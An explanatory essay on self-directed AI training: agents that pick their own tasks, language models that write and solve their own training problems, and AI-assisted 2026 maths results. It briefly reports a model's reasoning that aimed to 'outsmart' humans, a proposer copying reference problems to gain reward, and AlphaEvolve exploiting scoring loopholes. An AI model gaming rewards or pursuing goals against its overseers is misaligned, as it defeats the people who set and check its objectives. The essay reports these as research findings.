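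Voyager discovered 63 different items within 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison. Those agents had the same broad aim of exploring but lacked Voyager's curriculum and other parts of its design, so this result alone does not show how much the curriculum contributed.

To isolate that contribution, Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's proposals with two other curricula. One picked items at random from those that Voyager had obtained, and the number of discoveries fell by 93%, since players can't get many items until they have made the right tools. The other, written by people, did better than the random one but worse than GPT-4's.

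This comparison put the human curriculum at a disadvantage. The curriculum was a short, fixed list of steps towards mining a diamond, starting with collecting wood, but the score counted different items of any kind. Such a list will miss most other items, and it can't adapt if the agent starts in a desert with no trees. Wang and colleagues did not test a human curriculum aimed at variety, or a person who watched the agent and suggested its next task.

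GPT-4 also pursued a standard that people had set. Its instructions included the aim "to discover as many diverse things as possible" and told it not to propose tasks that were too hard. Voyager is therefore at degree three on the scale of goal autonomy. GPT-4 had learned from text across the internet, so people also heavily influenced what it treated as a sensible next step.

Voyager's skills helped with goals that people chose later. Wang and colleagues put Voyager in a new world with an empty inventory and asked it to make four items, including a compass and a golden sword. It made each item in all three attempts. Without its skill library, it usually still succeeded but took longer. AutoGPT, which had failed to make any of the four items, made three of them at least once when given the library. The skills helped AutoGPT even though it hadn't chosen any of the tasks that produced them.

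### Steering by what people find interesting

An agent that chooses tasks only by how much progress it is making can fill its training with tasks that nobody cares about, such as collecting three logs once it has learned to collect two. OMNI, a method from Clune's team, addresses this with two filters. The first finds tasks on which the agent is making progress. For the second, a language model is given what the agent can already do and picks the tasks that would be worthwhile next. In the team's experiments, agents with both filters did better than agents that trained on random tasks or chose by learning progress alone. A successor, OMNI-EPIC, has the language model write the code for new environments instead of choosing from a ready-made list.

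Methods like OMNI assume that language models share people's sense of what is interesting. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) points out that nobody had tested this assumption by directly comparing the choices of models and people. In a simple, controlled experiment, it finds that the two choose different goals. A language model can therefore be a useful filter without being a faithful substitute for human judgement. Developers who want people to steer the search will need to check the model's choices against those of real people.

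In another approach, quality-diversity search from human feedback, people only have to judge which of two results is more like a third. A model learns from these judgements what people count as different, and the search uses the model in place of a hand-written descriptor. On standard robotics tests, this did about as well as expert-written descriptors, and it also made an image generator's output more varied. People can therefore shape a search without specifying its goal, or even explaining what they are looking for.

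It is still unclear how far such steering can go. Hughes and colleagues propose a "proxy observer" inside the system to guide it towards results that people outside will find new and learnable. They see early evidence for this in methods like OMNI, but still regard directing an open-ended system as unsolved. A strict filter may reject odd intermediate results that are necessary for further progress, while a loose one allows endless variations on collecting logs. Beating random tasks over a limited training run doesn't show that a filter gets this balance right, because one that is too strict may cause problems only later, when the obvious tasks have run out.

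### Agents without a list of goals

The agents on the simulated island had neither a list of goals nor a filter. Cloos and colleagues found that after thirty hours these agents generally did better than newcomers on four measurable goals, including tower building. But what they learned was uneven. Twelve of the thirteen recorded a way to climb by combining jumping and moving. The other spent most of its time arranging cubes into figures such as a butterfly and a sailboat, and never got onto a raised platform, though any sensible lesson plan would have included climbing.

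Nobody corrected the agents' mistakes either. When the researchers deleted a false belief that an agent had written in its notes, its performance improved.

On the other hand, some agents discovered an effective technique that the researchers, who had designed the simulator, did not know was possible and so could not have included in a curriculum. This is a small example of what human curation can miss. It suggests combining the two approaches by requiring every agent to learn a list of basic skills and also giving it free time to explore. People would give up little control, since they would still choose what the agents use their skills for.

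### What people supplied

People built every world in these experiments, and with it the range of tasks that anything could choose from.

| World | What people supplied | What chose the next task |
|---|---|---|
| POET's courses | The kinds of obstacle and the scoring rule | Random changes and a difficulty filter |
| XLand | Landscapes, objects and a language for goals | Filters that used the agent's scores |
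| Robot navigation | A generator of random levels | Estimated regret or learnability |
| Text game | Every goal and its test of success | The agent's estimate of its own progress |
| Minecraft | The game and the aim of finding diverse things | GPT-4 |
| The island | Objects, physics and an instruction to be curious | The agent |

In the first three worlds, the agent did not choose its goals, so any gains came from a better training program rather than self-set goals. In the other three, the agent or its language model helped choose the goals, but these studies also lacked a control group of identical agents working on varied, human-designed tasks.

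The worlds also limited what agents could learn. People could solve one of AdA's test tasks by using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so AdA had hardly any chance to practice them. A better rule for choosing among the existing tasks might have found the few that involved tools, but it would have been simpler for a person to notice the failure and add more of them.

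## Language models that write their own training tasks

Unlike an agent in a simulated world, a language model can practice on anything it can write down, including most problems in mathematics and programming. GPT-4 proposed the tasks in Voyager but never learned from them itself. In newer systems, the model trains on the tasks it writes. The loop has four steps:

1. The model proposes a task.
2. The same model, or a copy of it, makes several attempts at a solution.
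3. A verifier checks the answers.
4. Reinforcement learning makes correct answers more likely and rewards the proposer for useful tasks.

If this loop could run indefinitely, developers would no longer need people to write training problems. That would be evidence that training can be open-ended, but not that superhuman AI requires it.

### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write and solve small problems about computer programs. They worried that people could not keep writing enough good problems, and that a system more intelligent than people might learn little from human-written ones.

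Each problem involves a program, an input and an output. The model sees part of this and has to work out the rest. There are three types of task:

- **Deduction:** predict the output from the program and the input. If the program reverses words and the input is "stop", the answer is "pots".
- **Abduction:** find an input that would make the program produce a given output. Any input that works counts as correct.
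- **Induction:** write the program, given a short description and some examples of inputs and outputs. The verifier tries the answer on further examples that the model has not seen.

The only example Zhao and colleagues supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. After that, the proposer receives a few of its own earlier problems and an instruction to write something different.

The verifier is Python, which runs each proposed program. It rejects programs that crash, load certain risky packages, or give different outputs when run twice. The output of each remaining program becomes the correct answer, so nobody has to write an answer key, and the model gets no credit for a wrong answer that sounds convincing.

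The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds:

r_propose = 0 if the success rate is 0 or 1; otherwise 1 − success rate

The reward is 0.75 for a task that the solver gets right in one attempt out of four, and 0.25 for one that it gets right in three out of four. Trivial and impossible tasks get no reward. The reward is highest for tasks that the solver can barely solve, whereas the learnability measure used for robot navigation favored tasks that the robot solved half the time.

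Absolute Zero is at degree three on the scale of goal autonomy. People chose the domain, the three types of task and the rewards, and the model chose the individual problems.

### Scores against models trained on human-written problems

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. Their best model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) averaged 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-curated problems used 57,000 mathematics problems and averaged 48.6. Absolute Zero led by only 0.3 points on coding, and its mathematics score of 39.1 was well behind the 45.8 of the best model trained on curated mathematics problems.

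The two models behind the headline result also had different starting points. The Absolute Zero model began as a version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, that already specialized in code. Its rival began as the general version. Sorting the results by starting model gives a fairer comparison:

| Starting model | Before this training | Best result with human-curated problems | Absolute Zero |
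|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, general | 39.8 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, coding | 40.2 | 44.3 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 20.5 | 19.2 |

Human-curated problems did better from two of the three starting points. Self-written problems were therefore roughly as useful as the curated collections in this comparison, even though the method used no human-written training problems. The benefit also grew with model size, from 5.7 points at three billion parameters to 10.2 at seven billion and 13.2 at fourteen billion.

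In an ablation on the general model, practicing on varied problems with reliable answers mattered more than skill at choosing them. When Zhao and colleagues stopped training the proposer and only prompted it for tasks, the average score fell from 46.8 to 45.4, so the model kept four fifths of its improvement without learning to choose better tasks. The average fell more when they hid the earlier problems from the proposer, to 43.8, and when they trained on deduction alone, to 43.3.

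During training, a model based on Llama wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need oversight. One strange passage is weak evidence that the model had adopted a goal, and the training did not reward outsmarting anyone. But a developer who no longer writes the tasks has fewer chances to notice when training goes wrong.

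### Training without an outside verifier

Python can check only problems that a program can settle. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to do without such a verifier. They made two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each question ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct.

The Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one. The reward is 1 if five answers match and 0.2 if nine do. A penalty lowers the reward for questions that resemble others in the same batch. After training, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the program keeps those with three to seven matching answers. The Solver trains on these, and the cycle repeats with the improved Solver.

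On seven mathematics benchmarks, this raised the average of an eight-billion-parameter model from 48.6 to 53.7, compared with 52.7 for Absolute Zero. A four-billion-parameter model rose from 42.6 to 49.9, compared with 46.4 for Absolute Zero. Training the proposer helped more here, at least for the smaller model. With questions from an untrained Challenger, the smaller model reached only 45.0, while the larger one reached 52.1, which was most of the improvement from the full method.

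Majority voting measures agreement, not correctness. If six of the ten answers contain the same mistake, the Solver learns to repeat it. The method also selects questions on which the answers disagree, where the most common answer is less reliable than it is on easy questions.

### Where the gains stop

Huang and colleagues found that models of every size they tested improved at first with R-Zero and then got worse, though larger models improved for longer. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first iteration. The four-billion-parameter model improved for three iterations before it declined.

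This happened partly because the questions got worse. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tracked the variety of R-Zero's questions by counting distinct pairs of neighboring words. The score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It later rose again, but only because the Challenger had begun to write extremely long questions, which contain more word pairs. The questions also became harder, mainly because they were longer rather than because they required deeper reasoning.

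In theory, rewarding difficulty should keep the questions improving. *Dr. Zero* (2026) takes this approach to train agents that answer questions with a search engine. As the solver gets better, simple questions earn the proposer less, which pushes it to write more complex ones. But *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) finds that existing methods do not keep learning over long periods. It traces the problem to rewards that depend only on the solver's success rate. A low success rate can mean that a question is deep, but it can also mean that the question is ambiguous, tedious or badly written. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a third role, a Judge, that develops alongside the Challenger and the Solver.

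*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports a study which found that these loops normally collapse unless the training data are filtered and the reward is based on something outside the model. R-Zero filters its questions, but its reward depends on how well the model's own answers agree with each other. Absolute Zero uses Python to meet both conditions. After 200 training steps, its seven- and fourteen-billion-parameter models were still improving on tasks like those they had trained on, but its three-billion-parameter model appeared to have leveled off. A reliable verifier seems to prevent the worst failures, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will keep improving.

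### What a little human data changes

Yu and colleagues then added a small amount of human data to R-Zero, calling their version R-Few. The Challenger receives zero to five human-written examples before it writes each question, and the Solver trains on a mix of human and generated questions of medium difficulty. The human examples are a random 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions from the web. The table gives average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning, and includes General-Reasoner, a model trained on the whole collection.

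| Training | Human-written examples | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | about 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | about 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The larger model did as well with a twentieth of the human data as with the full collection, but the smaller model still did much better with all of it. R-Few's questions also kept a stable length and variety throughout training, so the later ones weren't harder just because they were longer.

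When Yu and colleagues drew the examples from a single field, the model usually improved most in that field. Mathematics examples helped in many fields, and there were strong links between mathematics and physics and between business and economics. A developer could therefore use a few thousand examples to steer which fields a model improves in, and let the model write the rest of its training tasks.

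Human-written documents can also serve as a remedy, without any human-written questions. In SPICE, a method that Yu and colleagues include in their comparison, the model writes questions about documents from a large collection, and the correct answers come from the documents. SPICE scored 51.4 with the smaller model and 55.4 with the larger, close to R-Few in both cases.

A simpler method uses no human material. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) keeps an R-Zero proposer from repeating itself by randomly blocking part of its vocabulary. The extra variety raised an eight-billion-parameter solver's average score by 4.4 points, with the largest gains on competition mathematics. The tests differ from those for R-Few, so the two gains are not directly comparable. Random blocking can evidently supply some of the variety that human examples supply, but it cannot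 correct a wrong answer or steer the model towards a useful subject.

*CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the proposer for tasks that would change the model's parameters in a similar direction to training on a reference set of problems. The reward therefore depends on a task's relevance to that set and not just on its difficulty, so whoever chooses the set determines what the self-written tasks are meant to teach. With an outside reference set, the method had higher average scores than Absolute Zero in both coding and mathematics.

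CompassPlay also ran into a new form of cheating. In experiments with Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, the proposer's prompt also included the reference problems, so the proposer could earn rewards by copying them. Adding a reward for novelty reduced the copying. With that reward, CompassPlay solved as many problems as a rival method that rewarded difficulty, and it used 40% less computing time.

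### A mathematical model of the loop

*NOVA*, the analysis of models that retrain on their own accepted results, offers an explanation of why such loops narrow. It treats a model as a list of probabilities, one for each answer the model might generate, and retraining changes these probabilities in every round. In the simplest version,

Q_{t+1}(x) = Q_t(x) · exp(η · s_t(x)) / Z_t

Here Q_t(x) is the probability of answer x in round t, s_t(x) is its score, and η is the strength of retraining. Z_t rescales the results so they add up to 1. In the simplest case, an answer scores 1 if the verifier has already accepted it and 0 if not.

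Suppose two correct answers start out equally likely, and the model finds the first one early. That answer then has a score advantage of 1 in every round. If η is 0.5, each round multiplies the odds in its favor by e^0.5, or about 1.65. After 10 rounds the odds are e^5, or about 148 to 1. *NOVA* proves that if the advantage persists, there is a real chance of lock-in, meaning that the model never finds the second answer even if the loop runs forever.

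Anchoring limits how far retraining can shift the odds between two answers. In every round, it pulls the model back towards a fixed base distribution, such as the original model. If the base distribution gives both answers equal probability, the odds between them can never exceed e^(η/λ), where λ is the strength of the pull. With η at 0.5 and λ at 0.25, the limit is e^2, or about 7.4 to 1.

| Round | Odds without anchoring | Odds with anchoring |
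|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 12 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 |
| 10 | 148 to 1 | 6.0 to 1 |
| 20 | 22,026 to 1 | 7.2 to 1 |

An anchored model will eventually find every correct answer its base can produce if there are finitely many such answers, the loop never loses a result, and the verifier accepts no wrong answers and gives every correct one a fair chance. The theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes. R-Few's human examples may work partly as an anchor, since they keep returning the Challenger to material its own training hasn't changed. This is only an analogy, though, because *NOVA* describes changing probabilities rather than the details of training a neural network.

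#### The contamination trap

Verifiers that make mistakes cause a different problem. As the loop succeeds and new discoveries become rarer, errors make up a growing share of what it adds to its store. For example, a model might generate 10,000 answers per round, half of them wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones, 50 wrong answers get through each round. Early on, when 1,000 of the correct answers are new, errors make up about 5% of the additions. Later, when the model has found most of the easy results, perhaps only 10 correct answers per round are new, and the 50 wrong answers accepted each round make up 83% of the additions.

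To bring the share back to 5%, the verifier could accept only about one wrong answer in 9,500. It must therefore become far more accurate as discoveries become rarer. Retraining makes this worse because the accepted errors become more likely to recur.

The trap applies strongly to majority voting and to any science that tests ideas with noisy experiments. Proof checkers avoid it because they reject every invalid proof of the statement they receive.

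#### The cost of further discoveries

Even with a perfect verifier, the model gets diminishing returns because it keeps generating answers it has already found. *NOVA* assumes that some correct answers come up far more often than others, with the kth most common appearing with a probability proportional to k^−α, where α is greater than 1. The number of attempts needed to find D different answers then grows in proportion to D^α. Finding ten times as many answers takes about 32 times as many attempts if α is 1.5, and 100 times as many if α is 2.

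More computing power can only partly offset this. If computing power doubles every year and α is 1.5, the number of discoveries can double only every year and a half. The law also requires a steady share of the model's output to be correct, and *NOVA* warns that other ways of generating answers may lead to a different law. The paper's suggested values of α, from about 2 for elementary mathematics down to 1.05 for open problems, are placeholders, not measurements.

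#### What human guidance can add

Even with anchoring, the loop cannot in practice find answers that the model is extremely unlikely to produce. A language model gives almost any text some chance, but if the chance of an answer is one in 10^15, a model making a billion attempts a day would need about 2,700 years, on average, to produce it once.

*NOVA* proves that human guidance can bring such answers into reach, but the proof assumes that the guidance shifts the model to a distribution that includes them. *NOVA* also lists random mutation, combining earlier results and broader exploration as other possible sources of such a shift.

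When people help in more than one way, the gains multiply. Suppose an expert's hints triple the chance that the model generates a new correct answer, human review raises the share of correct answers that the loop accepts from 60% to 90%, and the expert's own proposals add another 10% to the total. Discoveries then rise by a factor of 3 × 1.5 × 1.1, or almost five. *NOVA* suggests putting human effort into guidance when the model has found nearly everything it can on its own, and into checking answers when no formal verifier exists.

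### New concepts and new standards

*NOVA* treats knowledge as a list of items to be discovered, and it acknowledges that this leaves out new measurements and new ways of framing a problem. Cao and Yang focus on these omissions and describe two gaps between current systems and open-ended intelligence.

The vocabulary gap is the difficulty of inventing new concepts and keeping them for later use, rather than recombining familiar ones. Their definition requires a new concept to save more across a family of problems than it takes to define, and to make some problems solvable that were beyond the system's search budget. Suppose a new function takes 20 lines of code to define and shortens ten programs by five lines each. It removes 50 lines, for a net saving of 30, but if only one program used it, the total code would grow by 15 lines.

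A system called DreamCoder has already done this on a small scale. It solves programming tasks, turns recurring fragments of its solutions into reusable functions, and uses these to solve further tasks. Cao and Yang regard it as a limited exception, because people supply its tasks and its standard of success. Absolute Zero also keeps its old programs, but shows them to the proposer as examples instead of building them into a library of tools for the solver.

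It is less clear that a superhuman system would have to close this gap. A model trained on human text begins with nearly every concept people have written about, and it might outperform people for a long time by combining those concepts better. Cao and Yang's argument is more convincing for problems that require an idea nobody has had yet.

The verifier gap is the difficulty of telling whether a new concept is worth keeping. Sometimes the standard is clear but slow to apply, as when a drug candidate needs years of clinical trials. It is harder to judge a concept that is useful only for problems nobody can state yet. Entropy, for example, became valuable through theories and technologies that came after it. The self-play methods described here reward a task for its immediate effect on the solver, so an idea earns no reward for becoming useful much later.

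Answers are hard to judge even for some problems that people can already state. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) covers fields where no program can check an answer, which makes it unclear how difficult a task is. Training may then swing between trivial and impossible tasks. The model that proposes tasks also tends to write tidy, familiar ones and neglect rarer, more demanding material, such as subtle metaphors.

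The verifier gap gives more support than anything else in this line of research to the view that AI must set its own goals. If no existing standard can recognize a valuable new idea, a system that only follows existing standards will discard it. But a system with its own standards can't predict which ideas will prove valuable either. Cao and Yang point out that human scientists deal with this problem by following their curiosity in many directions, so that some seemingly useless ideas survive until someone needs them. They suggest that AI may need populations of explorers that do the same. People could fund such a population, set its broad subject and decide later which of its ideas to develop.

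### How much people still supply

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, rank training methods by how much recurring work they leave to people. Their ladder has five levels:

| Level | Who keeps the learning going | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | People judge individual answers | Raters score each response |
| L1 | People supply standards that a program can reuse | A model trained on human ratings scores new responses |
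| L2 | Rewards no longer depend on human judgement | Majority voting on human-written questions |
| L3 | The system also generates its own tasks or environments | Absolute Zero and R-Zero |
| L4 | The model, its rewards, its tasks and its environments all develop together | None |

Yang and colleagues describe L4 as an idealized loop, and no method has yet shown safe, open-ended growth of this kind. They warn that models, task generators and evaluators could adapt to one another while performance stagnates or falls by any independent standard.

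Yang and colleagues hold that human intent remains essential even as supervision decreases, and that people can express it through objectives, initial data, tools, safety constraints and independent audits. A system could therefore reach the top of the ladder while people still chose its purpose, so the ladder does not measure how far a system chooses its own goals.

In programming, self-written tasks can already replace human-written practice problems, with Python checking the answers. In mathematics without a proof checker, they have done so only for a few rounds before the model needed outside input. They have not replaced the human text from which these models first learned, the human choice of subject and reward, or independent tests. Huang and colleagues tested R-Zero on benchmark problems with known answers and discovered that it was getting worse. Checking whether a model's answers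 agree with each other would not catch a mistake it makes every time.

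## Superhuman results on problems that people chose

Solving an open problem shows that a model has gone beyond what people know, which a benchmark of solved problems can't show. Between September and November 2026, AI systems settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. If people chose those problems, the results are counterexamples, at least in these fields, to the claim that an AI must choose its own goals to do superhuman work.

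| Result in 2026 | Who posed the problem | What people did during the search |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (September) | Clay Mathematics Institute, 2000 | OpenAI staff assigned it and passed ideas between groups of agents |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (October) | Impagliazzo and Paturi, 1999 | Nothing towards the core algorithm, according to Anthropic |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (November) | Clay Mathematics Institute, 2000 | Two mathematicians worked with AI throughout |
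| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | One mathematician guided the AI for months |

### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and becomes long and thin. It speeds up as it shrinks, but its total energy stays finite.

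OpenAI's staff chose the problem. On September 1 they heard a rumor that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. They decided to try their newest internal model on all the open ones and a few other important problems. The work on Navier–Stokes then went as follows:

1. Staff divided the official versions of the problem among separate groups of agents. Versions A and B ask for a proof that flows stay smooth, and versions C and D for a proof that they can break down.
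2. Staff also assigned easier problems. One concerned the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the friction inside a fluid. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that a singularity can form even without an outside force.
3. Staff concluded that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof.
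4. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and shared them.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents had started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write it in Lean and check it.

The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes and chose their own subgoals, which is degree two on the scale of goal autonomy. People chose the goal and made one of the most important decisions along the way, which was to treat the Euler proof as a stepping stone and devote all effort to it.

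That stepping stone was much easier to recognize than the flatworm, because the Euler equations are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. The rumor had also made the goal seem within reach. The rumor was wrong, since the mathematicians behind it had solved a version of the Euler problem, not a Millennium problem, but it led OpenAI to try.

The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens, or pieces of text, across all the problems they attempted, but only 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI announced no other Millennium solution that day. The staff improved their odds by trying many problems and moving resources to the one that looked most promising, since assigning a famous problem to thousands of agents doesn't guarantee a proof.

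### Where the method came from

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the result to a decade of human work. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found a likely singularity in the Euler equations with computer simulations of a fluid inside a cylinder whose halves spin in opposite directions. They then proved the singularity was real by bounding every possible error. Most researchers followed their approach, but Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that doesn't use computers in a 2021 dissertation supervised by Diego Córdoba.

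Their method adds infinitely many layers to a flow. Tao (2026), a mathematician who has worked on the same problem, explains that each new layer is a small, localized ripple, which the existing flow amplifies exponentially until the ripple dominates and the next one can begin. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had produced a singularity in the Euler equations this way. The force behind each layer was smooth, but the total force was not, and the Millennium problem requires it to be.

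Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, overcame this obstacle for the Euler equations with extensive help from language models. They announced their proof 12 hours before OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result. Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from work the pair had done with OpenAI's products. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw that work before its release, and that the two proofs differ significantly. It can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely.

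The dispute affects how much credit the agents deserve, but under either account people chose the problem and supplied much of the approach. Even if OpenAI is right, the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and Quanta concludes that both teams relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. If Buckmaster's suspicion is right, the agents also had indirect help from an unpublished project led by people.

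In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity with no outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that the proof made heavy use of AI but followed a familiar strategy. It first computes an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao calls this one of the approaches that experts had expected to work, and AI made it succeed.

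### An algorithm found without human help

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies all the rules.

Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so n switches have 2^n settings. Shortcuts exist, but Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that every method's worst-case time must grow like 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI refuted this in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a second refutation a day later. In both algorithms the exponent grows more slowly than n. If it grew like the square root of n, for example, 10,000 switches would take about 2^100 steps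 instead of 2^10,000.

Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, which makes this the most independent search of the four. But the model didn't have to decide that the question was worth asking. Impagliazzo and Paturi had asked it 27 years earlier, and so many results in computer science had since come to depend on the answer that seeing its importance didn't require good taste.

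The algorithm also shows how literally a system can meet a stated goal. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster of the two forms of OpenAI's version stops trying every setting and starts saving time only above 2^131,071 switches and rules, far more than any computer could store. This is not a flaw in the refutation, because the hypothesis is about growth without limit. But someone who wanted a faster way to design chips would have needed to set a different goal.

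People also had to work out what the model had done. Xu (2026) reports in *OpenAI Uses AI to Refute a Foundational Hypothesis*, an article in China Science Daily, that OpenAI asked the computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead an outside review, and Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before the release. They plan to write a proof that people can read in full.

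Two companies reached this result in the same month, which fits Merton's pattern of multiple discovery. By then, any sufficiently strong model could probably have solved the problem, whichever company set it to work.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is closely tied to the prime numbers. Riemann conjectured that, apart from an easily described family of exceptions, every point where it equals zero has a real part of ½. If he was right, the primes are distributed about as evenly as possible.

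Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member asked an unreleased Claude model to make a serious attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 subordinate copies of itself check its approaches, while people did little more than tell it to keep going. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it improved a longstanding lower bound on the share of zeros that obey it.

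Nobody had asked Claude for a better bound, and Anthropic calls it an unintended byproduct. Claude volunteered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a number theorist check the findings. This is the closest any of these systems came to choosing a goal. As with the radar engineer's melted candy bar, a search for one thing turned up another, and the searcher noticed. Still, mathematicians had been trying to raise this bound for decades, so Claude only had to recognize something that people already valued.

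The share of zeros is also a misleading measure of progress. The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that there was no pathway from any of Claude's approaches to the hypothesis itself. A search that rewarded only the share could reach 100% without proving the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros and a few exceptions would not lower the percentage.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports on an AI proof from October of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which keeps the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can lie. In November, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, produced with an internal Claude model.

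Alpöge had hoped to work on the problem since student days, and steered Claude towards combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. Claude then supplied many of the steps, some in areas where Alpöge had little expertise. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a digest of reactions to the proof, cites a description of this process as months of repeated, expert-guided work. Alpöge chose the goal and the general direction, and Claude went further in that direction than Alpöge could have.

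The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports four checks, which took them about a day:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
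- Several proof checkers, some of them written by outsiders in other programming languages, accepted the proof.

Only the first check needs human judgement about what the words mean. The other checks are mechanical, so mathematicians could trust the proof before anyone understood it.

Alpöge released no readable paper, because the written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. The proof is new to people, but at present they can learn very little from it. This matters for the output claim, because if most superhuman work were this hard to learn from, it would not be open-ended for people under Hughes and colleagues' definition. Mathematicians may well extract the ideas in time, though, and Tao notes that they at least have a human author to ask.

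### How the solvers learn

People's choice of the final problem doesn't settle the training claim, because a model could have acquired its skill from an endless supply of tasks that nobody wrote.

AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind, learned from problems that people wrote and from variants it generated itself. According to DeepMind's 2025 paper in Nature, a language model turned about a million human-written problems into about 80 million formal statements in Lean, which AlphaProof practiced proving or disproving. For especially hard problems, it generated millions of variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on those before returning to the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Together with a second system for geometry, it earned enough points for a silver medal, though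 it took days to solve problems that contestants have hours to complete.

AlphaProof's variants form an automatic curriculum for a target that people set, as in Clune's target-task approach. Lean checks every proof, so AlphaProof also avoids the contamination trap that *NOVA* describes, no matter how many variants it generates.

AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's system for improving programs, has the same division of labor without the practice problems. It has found faster ways to multiply matrices and better circuits for chips, each time using a measure of success that people supplied. In 2025 Tao and three other mathematicians tried it on 67 problems, writing a scoring rule for each. The system matched the best known answer on most of them and improved on several. Sometimes it exploited a loophole in a rule instead of solving the problem, and the mathematicians had to write a stricter rule, so they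 could not finish defining the targets before the search began.

Developers first pretrain the general models behind the 2026 results to predict huge amounts of collected text, then train them further on tasks with rewards. Genewein and colleagues report that training on synthetic reinforcement-learning tasks and highly curated data has begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more. Frontier models may soon spend most of their training attempting tasks rather than imitating text.

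Hughes and colleagues forecast in 2024 that progress from scaling up on passive data would soon plateau. The change in training is what one would expect if developers agreed, but it doesn't confirm the forecast, because nobody has kept scaling up a frontier model on passive data alone to see where progress stops. Overall progress hasn't slowed either. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware gets 1.5 times better per dollar, spending on it grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become 3 times more efficient, which multiplies to about 11 times more effective computing power. Some of the gain in algorithms may come from the new kinds of training, and the estimate doesn't separate out that part.

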